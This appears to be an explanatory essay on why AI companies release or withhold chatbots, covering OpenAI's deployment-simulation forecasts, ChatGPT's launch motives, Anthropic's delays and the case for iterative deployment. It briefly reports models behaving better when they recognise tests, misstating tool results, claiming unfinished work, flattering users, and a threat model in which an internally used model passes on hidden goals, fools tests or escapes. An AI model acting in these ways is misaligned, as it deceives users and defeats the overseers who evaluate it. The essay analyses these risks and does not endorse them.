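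Some risks are visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a request that looks harmless unless one knows that the same person had earlier hinted at doing harm. ChatGPT now keeps short notes of these signs for a limited time. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Tests that treat each conversation separately would miss these cases, even if the conversations were long.

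### Testing on staff

A large company can test a chatbot on its own employees before releasing it. Google said in May 2022 that thousands of its employees had tested LaMDA. It said this had improved LaMDA's replies and reduced the number of inaccurate or offensive ones, but did not say by how much.

Such a trial can be big enough to find fairly rare failures. If 5,000 employees each exchanged 50 messages with the chatbot, the 250,000 replies would have a 71% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 200,000 replies. Employees can also describe a problem to the people who can fix it, and the company can stop the trial without a public scandal.

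But employees of a technology company differ from the public. They are all adults with jobs, most understand roughly what a language model is, and they know that their employer may read what they type. Few will spend an evening trying to make the chatbot praise Hitler, or confide in it late at night. Google's red-teamers still found harmful outputs after thousands of employees had tested the chatbot.

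### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a new model on the public's conversations before releasing it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced the method to general readers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

OpenAI starts with a real conversation between a user and an earlier model, chooses one of the user's messages at random, and deletes everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. Other models check each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour and search the whole collection for new ones. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain a certain failure, OpenAI forecasts that users will encounter it at that rate. After the release, it measures real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

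The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. All came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4 and were used to check the forecasts for that model. The data excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to only part of what people do with ChatGPT.

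The typical forecast was fairly good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. A few of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much accuracy varied (rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
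| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have been very useful as a warning that false statements about tools would triple. The last was off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction. Williams and colleagues registered an initial set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They made the final forecasts with an improved version of the method after the release, but before they looked at the measured rates.

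They also compared the method with a forecast of no change from one model to the next. The simulation came closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours and was no better overall. Many rates had barely changed, which made the no-change forecast hard to beat. Rates changed by at least half for 11 behaviours, and the simulation came closer for eight of those. Across three releases, it correctly predicted whether a large change would be an increase or a decrease in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts.

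### The calculator case

OpenAI's best evidence that replay can find a new failure is the misuse of the browser as a calculator, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on a simulated release of that model and concluded that the search would have found the behaviour before any user did. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. But it was an easy case, because they searched in hindsight and the behaviour was unusually common.

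The same behaviour also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the model reached its tools. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with what it had done originally. They estimated that with a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove much of the problem.

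The problem of missing rare failures is harder to fix. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. New kinds of failure have to be more common than that to be found, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. When the researchers searched GPT-5.4's real conversations, they assumed they would notice a new failure only if it appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations, this let them rule out new failures that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a simulation of a million conversations.

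Models are also less likely to recognise replay as a test, and behave better because of it, than they are with traditional tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and between 99% and 100% of those from traditional tests. A traditional test can therefore miss a failure even when it covers the right subject and contains plenty of messages.

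The method is less suited to harms that develop slowly. The new model writes only one reply in a conversation that an older model has shaped, and the user never reacts to it. Early experiments with several replies did not improve the forecasts, though they also could not reproduce weeks of repeated use of the new model. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, but the cause may have been the same technical mismatch as in the calculator case.

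OpenAI has also replayed about 120,000 of its employees' sessions with its programming agent, Codex, to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. A programming agent may edit files or send data over the network, so letting an untested model repeat the work on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a third model one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use.

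### Where the conversations come from

These simulations all need conversations from an earlier release. A company with hundreds of millions of users can now learn a lot about its next model without releasing it, but a newcomer has to release its own chatbot publicly or use someone else's conversations.

OpenAI also tested forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. When tested on the WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 misused the browser at a rate similar to that in real use, although the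 users who wrote them had never encountered the behaviour.

Outside researchers could therefore run a rough version of this test on any company's model that they can send prompts to. They usually would not see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to judge whether the model was being deceptive. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for deceptive behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

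WildChat worked much worse for failures connected with longer tasks and tools, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other behaviours. Few people in 2023 asked a chatbot to carry out a long task on its own, so WildChat, which itself exists only because of a public release, contains few conversations that would bring out such failures. OpenAI's own logs have the same weakness whenever a new model can do something the last one couldn't, because people start asking for it only after they have access.

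## Whether the stated reasons were the deciding ones

Developers have learned things from public conversations that they could hardly have learned any other way, which makes their research reasons for release believable. But a release can have benefits that weren't the reason for it. For example, ChatGPT also made OpenAI one of the most powerful companies in its industry, which almost nobody there seems to have expected.

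A developer's private motive is whatever moved the people who decided to release the chatbot, and it may differ from the stated reason. An effect is what happened afterwards, whether or not anyone wanted it. A motive was decisive if, without it, the company would have kept the chatbot back or released it at another time, so a stated reason can be sincere without being decisive.

Outsiders can check whether a company's conduct fits its stated reasons, though they can't observe its motives. A company that wants data should have a plan for using or publishing it. If it wants to find failures, it should have people ready to read users' reports, and it should fix or withdraw the chatbot when a failure is serious. If it calls the release a research preview, it should say when the preview will end, or what has to happen first.

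Some of these checks are weak because a company that only wanted to sell a chatbot would also keep the logs and fix embarrassing errors. Conduct that disadvantages the company, such as publishing data that rivals can use, is better evidence.

### What the companies did next

| | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen (Google) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations and ratings | Meta published over 353,000 conversations | Google kept the ratings | OpenAI kept the conversations |
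| Fixes | Meta published test results for a retrained model | Google described new filters but gave no error rates | OpenAI announced updates, but not how much users' reports had contributed |
| Charging | Never | Never for the app | From February 2023, about two months after launch |
| Research label | Meta never made the chatbot a product | Google also called its next chatbot, Bard, an experiment | OpenAI set no end date, and the label was still on the free version in May 2023 |

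Meta's conduct fits its stated goals best. It shared the data as promised, giving up an advantage over other developers. It kept BlenderBot 3 online after the chatbot repeated antisemitic tropes in its first week, and it was still collecting conversations in mid-November. Meta had predicted offensive replies and wanted to study them, although leaving the chatbot online looks bad for the safety goal. Its treatment of Galactica is harder to reconcile with a research purpose. The team had wanted people to see the model's flaws, and people found them immediately, but Meta closed the demo after three days.

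Google had said it would use the ratings to improve future products, so its later commercial use of LaMDA is what it had announced.

ChatGPT's record is mixed. OpenAI had not promised to publish anything, and when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had used lessons from ChatGPT to improve the new model's behaviour. But it also moved quickly to sell the chatbot. Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that the company opened a waiting list for a commercial version in mid-January, about six weeks after the launch. A $20 monthly subscription followed in February.

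Charging for subscriptions doesn't prove that the research reason was false. Each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents in computing, and ChatGPT had more than 30 million users by then, so the experiment needed funding. The lack of an end date gives more reason to doubt the research reason. OpenAI was selling subscriptions while still calling the free version a research preview, and it didn't explain in the announcement what it had to learn before dropping the label. The label also lowered expectations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that OpenAI had offered "no guarantees" that the service would stay up.

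### The decision to release ChatGPT

The chatbot began as research. According to Kahn, OpenAI first thought of the chat interface as a way to improve its language models, because users' replies would constantly show where the model had done well or badly. Schulman told Patel that the project also grew out of WebGPT, an earlier system that answered questions by searching the web. People wanted to ask follow-up questions, so the next version had to be conversational. The team gave the chatbot to friends and family and was already considering a public release.

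The trial went poorly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data. According to an account quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI decided to shelve the general chatbot in the autumn of 2022. It reversed the decision in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on with its own staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had caused a boom in AI.

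A New York Times column of February 2023, reprinted as Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, gives the most specific explanation of the timing. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a chatbot built on an older model within two weeks, and ChatGPT opened 13 days later. People with knowledge of the company said some executives feared rivals would release their own chatbots first and upstage GPT-4. The executives also reasoned that feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one.

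This account makes it possible to roughly separate the two motives. OpenAI originally planned to open a chatbot to the public a few months later and collect feedback then. The wish for feedback explains why OpenAI wanted a public chatbot at all. It also explains some of the hurry, since OpenAI could still apply lessons from ChatGPT to GPT-4 before releasing it. The fear of rivals better explains the two-week deadline, and it also explains why OpenAI was willing to launch with a model it knew was out of date.

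OpenAI may have hurried for other reasons. On a podcast that OpenAI (2025) published, Turley said the approaching holidays had pushed the team to get something out. OpenAI was also raising money. Documents seen by Kahn projected a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022, on revenue of just under $30 million, so the company badly needed investors. OpenAI told Kahn that the timing was coincidental. The same documents forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and over $1 billion for 2024. These forecasts show that OpenAI had large commercial hopes by January, but they were reported after ChatGPT's success, so they are poor evidence of what anyone hoped for in November.

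### A low-key research preview

The people who made ChatGPT say they expected little from it, and there is good evidence for this. According to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days, and "low-key research preview" became a joke that employees printed on laptop stickers.

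OpenAI seems not to have planned ChatGPT as a major commercial launch, for which it would probably have bought more capacity. Turley said that nothing was set up to run a product. The company ran out of processors and database connections, and ChatGPT was often down. The first version did not save users' past conversations. The team thought people would want that feature but left it out because it was "adamant to get feedback and data as quickly as we could".

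Afterwards, Altman also tried to dampen the excitement. When Brockman announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to two people who saw the exchange. Others familiar with Altman's views said he worried that hype would provoke regulators and raise expectations for later models too high.

OpenAI deliberated over the release despite its low expectations. Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, said that executives had spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. Some doubted that releasing it was right or worth their time. A history of the launch from The Verge, copied by TechYes (2024), describes a debate about whether to wait for GPT-4. The team had also just watched Galactica fail. The night before the release, Ilya Sutskever,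 the chief scientist, asked the chatbot ten hard questions. His colleague Mark Chen recalled that Sutskever found only about five of the answers acceptable.

Executives feared losing a race for an audience that their own staff put at 100,000 people or fewer. One possible explanation is that the people placing bets were not the ones who were worried. Another is that even a small audience can matter a great deal to a company if it includes investors, researchers and the programmers who buy access to its models.

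Nearly all these accounts come from anonymous sources or from insiders recalling a success. Insiders have some reason to prefer the story of a modest experiment that surprised its makers, because it is more flattering than one about a company rushing to beat its rivals. The bet and the failing servers are harder to attribute to that preference.

### More than one motive

The research reason could still have been sincere, since people in a company can support the same decision for different reasons. A researcher may want conversations to study while an executive wants to be first, and a public release serves both. If feedback had been only an excuse, OpenAI would probably have ignored it once users arrived. Instead, the company regularly used feedback to train its models, sometimes with bad results, as in the flattery episode of April 2025.

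Still, OpenAI's launch announcement gave users only the research reason. As far as anyone can tell, that reason was true, but the announcement left out another motive that seems to have determined the launch date.

A company's conduct can show which of two motives was stronger only when they would lead to different actions. OpenAI could launch faster with a small team and few meetings, but to find safety failures it had reason to tell the people whose job was to handle them. According to The Atlantic, many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise that the launch had happened. OpenAI did ask users for reports and offered prizes, so it wasn't indifferent to failures. But a company whose main purpose was to find them would have made sure that its safety staff knew about the release.

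### What the board knew

OpenAI's board did not know either. At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled the company and had to keep it to its mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit. In May 2026, two former members gave sworn testimony about the launch in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused its leaders of betraying that mission.

Shivon Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release without any communication, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field. Helen Toner said in a recorded deposition that she had found out from screenshots on Twitter. But according to Business Insider's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both accounts may be true,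 and Altman did not tell her in either.

Neither witness was neutral. Musk's lawyers called Zilis, who has four children with him. Toner had voted to fire Altman in 2023. But Toner had told the same story in public two years before the trial, and the two women agree on the main point. The advisory jury later sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about duties to a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle why OpenAI released ChatGPT.

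One innocent explanation is that OpenAI considered the release too minor an experiment to tell the board about. That would fit the low-key label, but it is hard to reconcile with Lightcap's memory of a whole executive meeting on the subject. Toner concluded more harshly that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Her testimony means that the directors responsible for the mission never got to weigh the risks of releasing ChatGPT against what OpenAI might learn, but it doesn't establish what Altman wanted from the release.

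Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that while the company was developing the GPT models, there was no sense that they could be commercial products. This can only apply to the early models, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for more than two years when it released ChatGPT.

### Google changes its mind

Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI did, but its executives refused to open a public demo, partly on safety grounds. Google also had more to lose than a start-up, because people rely on its search engine for correct answers. In December 2022, its leaders told staff that a chatbot's mistakes would harm Google's reputation more than a small company's.

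By then ChatGPT was threatening the search business. Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on many of its AI products. On 6 February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot built on a version of LaMDA. In a promotional example, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. On 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google began giving people in the United States and Britain access to Bard from a waiting list.

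Google's release of Bard in 2023 is about as close as this history comes to a controlled experiment. The company and its published principles were the same as in 2022, and Bard ran on a model from the same family, LaMDA. Google had improved its filters, but the biggest change was the success of a rival product, ChatGPT. That success did not make LaMDA safer to release, which suggests that safety was not the only thing holding it back.

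Google's earlier caution could still have been genuine. By February, millions of people had used ChatGPT and knew that chatbots make things up, so Google could reasonably expect them to forgive a few mistakes. Releasing a chatbot now posed less risk to its reputation, and Google had more to lose by not having one. But this doesn't show that the chatbot had become safer for its users.

### Anthropic keeps Claude back

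In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training the first version of Claude. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* (2024) that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, chose to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it, because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

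Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right to wait, but that the decision was "not totally clear-cut". The race began anyway, and Perrigo estimated that waiting had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In a 2026 podcast interview covered by NDTV, Amodei said the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI and that the world had probably gained a few months.

The OpenAI executives who hurried ChatGPT's release feared a rival's chatbot, but the New York Times column doesn't name the rival. If it was Anthropic, Claude added to the pressure on OpenAI even though Anthropic hadn't released it.

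The decision became the leading example in an argument about how to judge AI companies' intentions. *Decoding Intentions* (2023) is a policy brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It proposes looking for costly signals because, in the words of CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, "Talk is cheap". These signals are statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through.

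The brief distinguishes four kinds of cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can accept sunk costs at the start, for example by building test facilities. Installment costs are spread over time, as with continued inspections. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the company may recover them later, for example if it invests in models that are easier to understand and then benefits from them.

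Imbrie and colleagues classed the delay of Claude as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover. They contrasted this with the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested it. Writing a system card takes work, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a market.

### How much the delay reveals

A little algebra shows when restraint is good evidence of a concern for safety. Let C be the revenue a company expects to lose by waiting, R the value of the good reputation it expects to gain, and V the value it places on avoiding a race. It will wait if

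R + V > C

Suppose waiting costs a company 100 and the reputation it gains by waiting is worth 30. A company that cares only about money will release, so one that waits must value avoiding a race at more than 70. But if the company expects waiting to cost only 20, it would wait for the sake of its reputation even if it had no interest in safety, so an observer can't tell from the delay whether it cares about safety.

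The delay should be judged by what Anthropic expected it to cost in the summer of 2022. Amodei knew that Claude could bring fame and fortune, but the figure of billions comes from hindsight, after ChatGPT's success, which OpenAI's own employees had underestimated at least tenfold. The delay was therefore probably a weaker signal than its eventual cost suggests.

Anthropic may also have recovered part of the cost. According to Perrigo, many people concerned with AI safety trusted Amodei more because of the decision. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, described the company's essential bet as showing "that a safer technology makes more money". If that bet pays off, later earnings could offset some of the lost revenue. A possible financial benefit doesn't make the motive insincere, just as OpenAI's later revenue doesn't make its research reason false.

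A signal can also become outdated. Anthropic's earlier sacrifice was real, but it did not guarantee that the company would make another. The company later tried to bind itself by promising not to release models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in Perrigo's article that such voluntary policies could easily give way to the profit motive. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally when safety measures lagged behind, arguing that stopping alone would not help if its rivals carried on.

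### OpenAI's response

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she and her co-authors published the brief in October 2023. Altman objected, and emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her. He considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (Mowshowitz, 2023). Senior leaders then discussed whether Toner should leave the board. She defended the brief as an academic analysis. In the deposition played in court in 2026, she said Altman had asked to speak with her and was concerned about the paper's content, according to Local News Matters (2026).

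Altman had a point about her two roles, since a regulator might well take a director's criticism as an admission. But his reported objection was about the damage to OpenAI, not whether ChatGPT's release had encouraged rivals to cut corners. Mowshowitz thought it obvious that the release had set off a race, and pointed out that OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular.

OpenAI could have made a better reply to the brief, which treats holding back as a sign of concern for safety. A company that sincerely believed early release made AI safer would think waiting less responsible. It would release its chatbot early, as would a company interested only in money, so the cost of waiting could not be used to tell them apart.

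## The argument that public release makes AI safer

Before OpenAI came to see early release as the responsible choice, it held back GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only a version less than a tenth that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

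OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company changed its approach because it no longer expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. If AGI did arrive that way, developers could learn little about the dangerous system from the weaker ones before it, and could only practise being careful. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of more and more useful systems, and expects people to learn how to make each one safe by using the one before it.

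OpenAI has revised what it says about GPT-2 on that page. In an earlier version, preserved in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called its old level of caution "disproportionate" and said it "didn't release the model". It now calls the caution "outsized" and says it "initially" didn't release the model. The current version is fairer because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and studied the risks between them. GPT-2 therefore looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than the approach that iterative deployment replaced.

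OpenAI has not set out its case as a formal argument. Pieced together from its posts, the case needs roughly six premises:

1. Some failures appear only in public use.
2. The harms of present systems are small and reversible.
3. Developers act on what they find.
4. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.
5. Society needs time to adapt, and gets it by using each system as it arrives.
6. Nothing less than open release would do.

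OpenAI also wants to "put the benefits of AI into people's hands", which is a reason for release but not a safety reason.

### Failures that appear only in public use

OpenAI argues that developers must test systems in the real world because theory can't predict every problem. But the public was not always the first to find the problems. A tester in India had reported Bing Chat's hostility at least ten weeks before Microsoft launched it, and the flattering version of GPT-4o felt off to OpenAI's own staff before its release. OpenAI can now also catch some failures by replaying old conversations with a new model.

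In OpenAI's defence, a company can't tell from an odd reply in a trial how often the problem will occur or how much harm it will do, and replay is poorly suited to harms that develop slowly. The premise is therefore strongest for harms that depend on who uses the chatbot and for how long, though it is often false for a single bad reply.

### Harms that are small and reversible

A developer can withdraw a hosted chatbot quickly, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. But the withdrawal didn't help people who had already acted on the chatbot's advice. Nor could OpenAI have stopped Google's rush to compete by withdrawing ChatGPT, whose release had prompted it.

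OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. The disagreement for now is over the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. Evidence of a slow or uncertain harm would rarely meet that standard.

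The best reply is that mistakes do less damage with a weak system than with a strong one. Whether this justifies early release depends on how people learn about harms, and economists who have modelled the question have reached opposite conclusions.

Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), found that if regulators learn about harms from real use, society should generally adopt AI sooner so that it discovers the harms sooner. The case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), found that society should adopt a risky technology slowly at first and faster later. In their main model, people learn about the danger over time no matter how widely they use the technology, so they can learn by waiting without exposing themselves to it. A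 disaster may also do damage that they can't undo by giving up the technology.

An example much simpler than either model shows how the two assumptions interact. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but has a 20% chance of being harmful and doing 30 a year of damage instead. Society can start using it now or in a year. In one version of the example, a year of use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and in the other, a year of research would reveal this just as well.

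| | Harm stops when use stops | Harm continues until the ten years are over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only use reveals the danger | Start now: 74. Start in a year: 66 | Start now: 20. Start in a year: 18 |
| A year of research reveals it too | Start now: 74. Start in a year: 72 | Start now: 20. Start in a year: 72 |

The expected net benefit of 74 is the sum of 2 in the first year (80% of 10, minus 20% of 30) and 8 in each of the other nine, because society stops using the technology if it proves harmful. If society can't stop the harm, the expected net benefit over ten years is 80 minus 20% of 300, or 20.

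Waiting is the better choice in only one of the four cases, when the harm is irreversible and research can reveal it without use. If only use can reveal an irreversible harm, waiting delays the same risk, and if the harm would be severe enough, the best choice would be never to start. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether people have to use AI to learn what is wrong with it, though how much that matters depends on whether the harm is reversible.

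The example leaves out the option of a small pilot. If society could learn just as much in a year by letting 1% of people use the technology, the expected value would be about 71.5 even if the harm were irreversible, which is almost as good as learning from research. Most of the case for a full release therefore depends on society learning more from it than from a pilot.

### Whether developers act on what they find

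OpenAI has often acted on the failures it learned about, including flattery and poor replies to people in distress, but it was slow to start testing for either.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that researchers and other staff at the two companies feared executives would choose profits over safety. If executives do, more information about failures won't make AI much safer.

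But a public release also puts pressure on a developer that a private trial doesn't. Microsoft launched Bing Chat despite the tester's warning, but acknowledged the problem about a week later, after journalists had seen it too. This is a better argument for openness than OpenAI's own because it holds even if the developer isn't conscientious. However, it depends on outsiders seeing the failure, which they often can't if it happens in private conversations.

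### Whether the lessons carry over

OpenAI's argument depends mainly on this premise, because if developers learn nothing about later systems from a chatbot's failures, releasing it makes only chatbots safer.

OpenAI calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive". For example, years of experience with ChatGPT were not enough for OpenAI to anticipate some failures of a later model that could work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests had not captured these failures, partly because the tests suited models that worked on shorter tasks.

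A researcher who spoke to Mills worried that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working. A method can fail on the first model capable of deceiving its developer even if it worked perfectly on every weaker model.

OpenAI could reply that the habits it learns from releasing models carry over to later ones, even when particular findings don't. It limited use of the long-running model, monitored it, cut off access when problems appeared, and built new tests from those problems. A company that had never released anything might have done all of this less well. But these habits only help if the first serious failure leaves time to use them. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would advocate international approaches to determining when AI development should slow or stop, which suggests it may doubt that there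 will be time.

### Time for society to adapt

OpenAI believes that steady releases let people get used to AI in small steps. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that daily life had changed little when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation. It added that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search.

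This could mean that people had adapted calmly, or that they hadn't noticed and that using a chatbot mainly teaches people about chatbots. Releases can also shorten the time people have to adapt, since ChatGPT's success made Google speed up its own work.

Secrecy also has risks, though. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the example of image generators. People who know that a model can make photorealistic pictures of anything can be more sceptical of pictures, which makes them harder to fool. A developer could provide some of this knowledge by announcing what a model can do, without giving anyone access to it. But ChatGPT's history suggests that an announcement reaches few people compared with a chat page they can try, since the underlying technology had been on sale for months before most people heard of it.

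### Whether anything less would do

The five premises so far support letting some people use each system before the next one arrives, but they don't establish that everyone must be able to use it.

OpenAI's own writing counts against the stronger claim. *How we think about safety and alignment* allows that OpenAI might limit a model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release tools developed by the AI instead of the AI itself. The failures of the long-running model emerged during limited internal use. OpenAI said the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. If so, the term now includes a much more cautious practice than opening ChatGPT to anyone with an account.

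A limited pilot can find a rare failure almost as reliably as open release, with far less harm. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a pilot of 300,000 conversations has a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and will encounter it three times on average. Opening the same model straight away to 100 million conversations would produce about 1,000 such failures.

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 3% chance of appearing in the pilot, but would appear about ten times in 100 million public conversations. The pilot also misses failures that occur only among people it leaves out. If a chatbot fails only with distressed teenagers, a pilot limited to adults won't reveal the failure, however many conversations it includes.

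Users may not notice or report the failures they encounter. BlenderBot 3's users reported about 4% of its inappropriate messages. At that rate, there would be only about an 11% chance that anyone in the pilot reported one of the three failures, so the developer would need people or models to read the conversations. A large release with 1,000 failures would still produce about 40 reports. This is a weak argument for a large release, though, because a developer can read the logs of a pilot.

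Compared with a pilot, open release therefore mainly helps developers discover very rare failures and new kinds of user. It also puts outside pressure on developers and helps more of the public understand AI, which a pilot can't easily do. But a developer can get nearly all of these advantages by running a pilot first and then releasing openly, so they don't justify skipping the pilot.

### Claude Mythos

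In 2022, companies that didn't release a chatbot mostly left it in the laboratory. By 2026, the leading companies were using their best models for their own research, including research on the next models, while the public did not yet have access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the main example.

Anthropic began using the first version of its Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In April, Anthropic sent a preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It kept the model from everyone else because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

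On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with guardrails against risky uses such as cybersecurity work (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, 2026). The US government then placed export controls on Fable, and the public lost access for a time. The government also restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The public later got Fable back. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is available only through programmes for trusted users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic therefore no longer withholds Mythos from the public altogether, only the less restricted version. At the end of November, Anthropic paused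 the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### The case against delaying release alone

The AI Futures Project's post appeared while Fable was under export controls. Its author tentatively argued that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

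The argument is that a developer can use a model to build a more capable successor before releasing it to the public. If the first model has goals that nobody intended, or secretly serves a few people inside the company, it may pass those goals or that loyalty on. The successor may then be able to seem safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. A check just before public release would come too late, because the developer would already have used the model in research, which is the harmful step.

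Delay also widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders know about AI. Governments and independent researchers would base their decisions on weaker models, and power would concentrate in the company with the stronger one. The author thought Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

Some laws also focus on public release rather than internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before publicly releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable models). The author worried that such rules could delay release while leaving internal use untouched, and thought they might do more harm than good.

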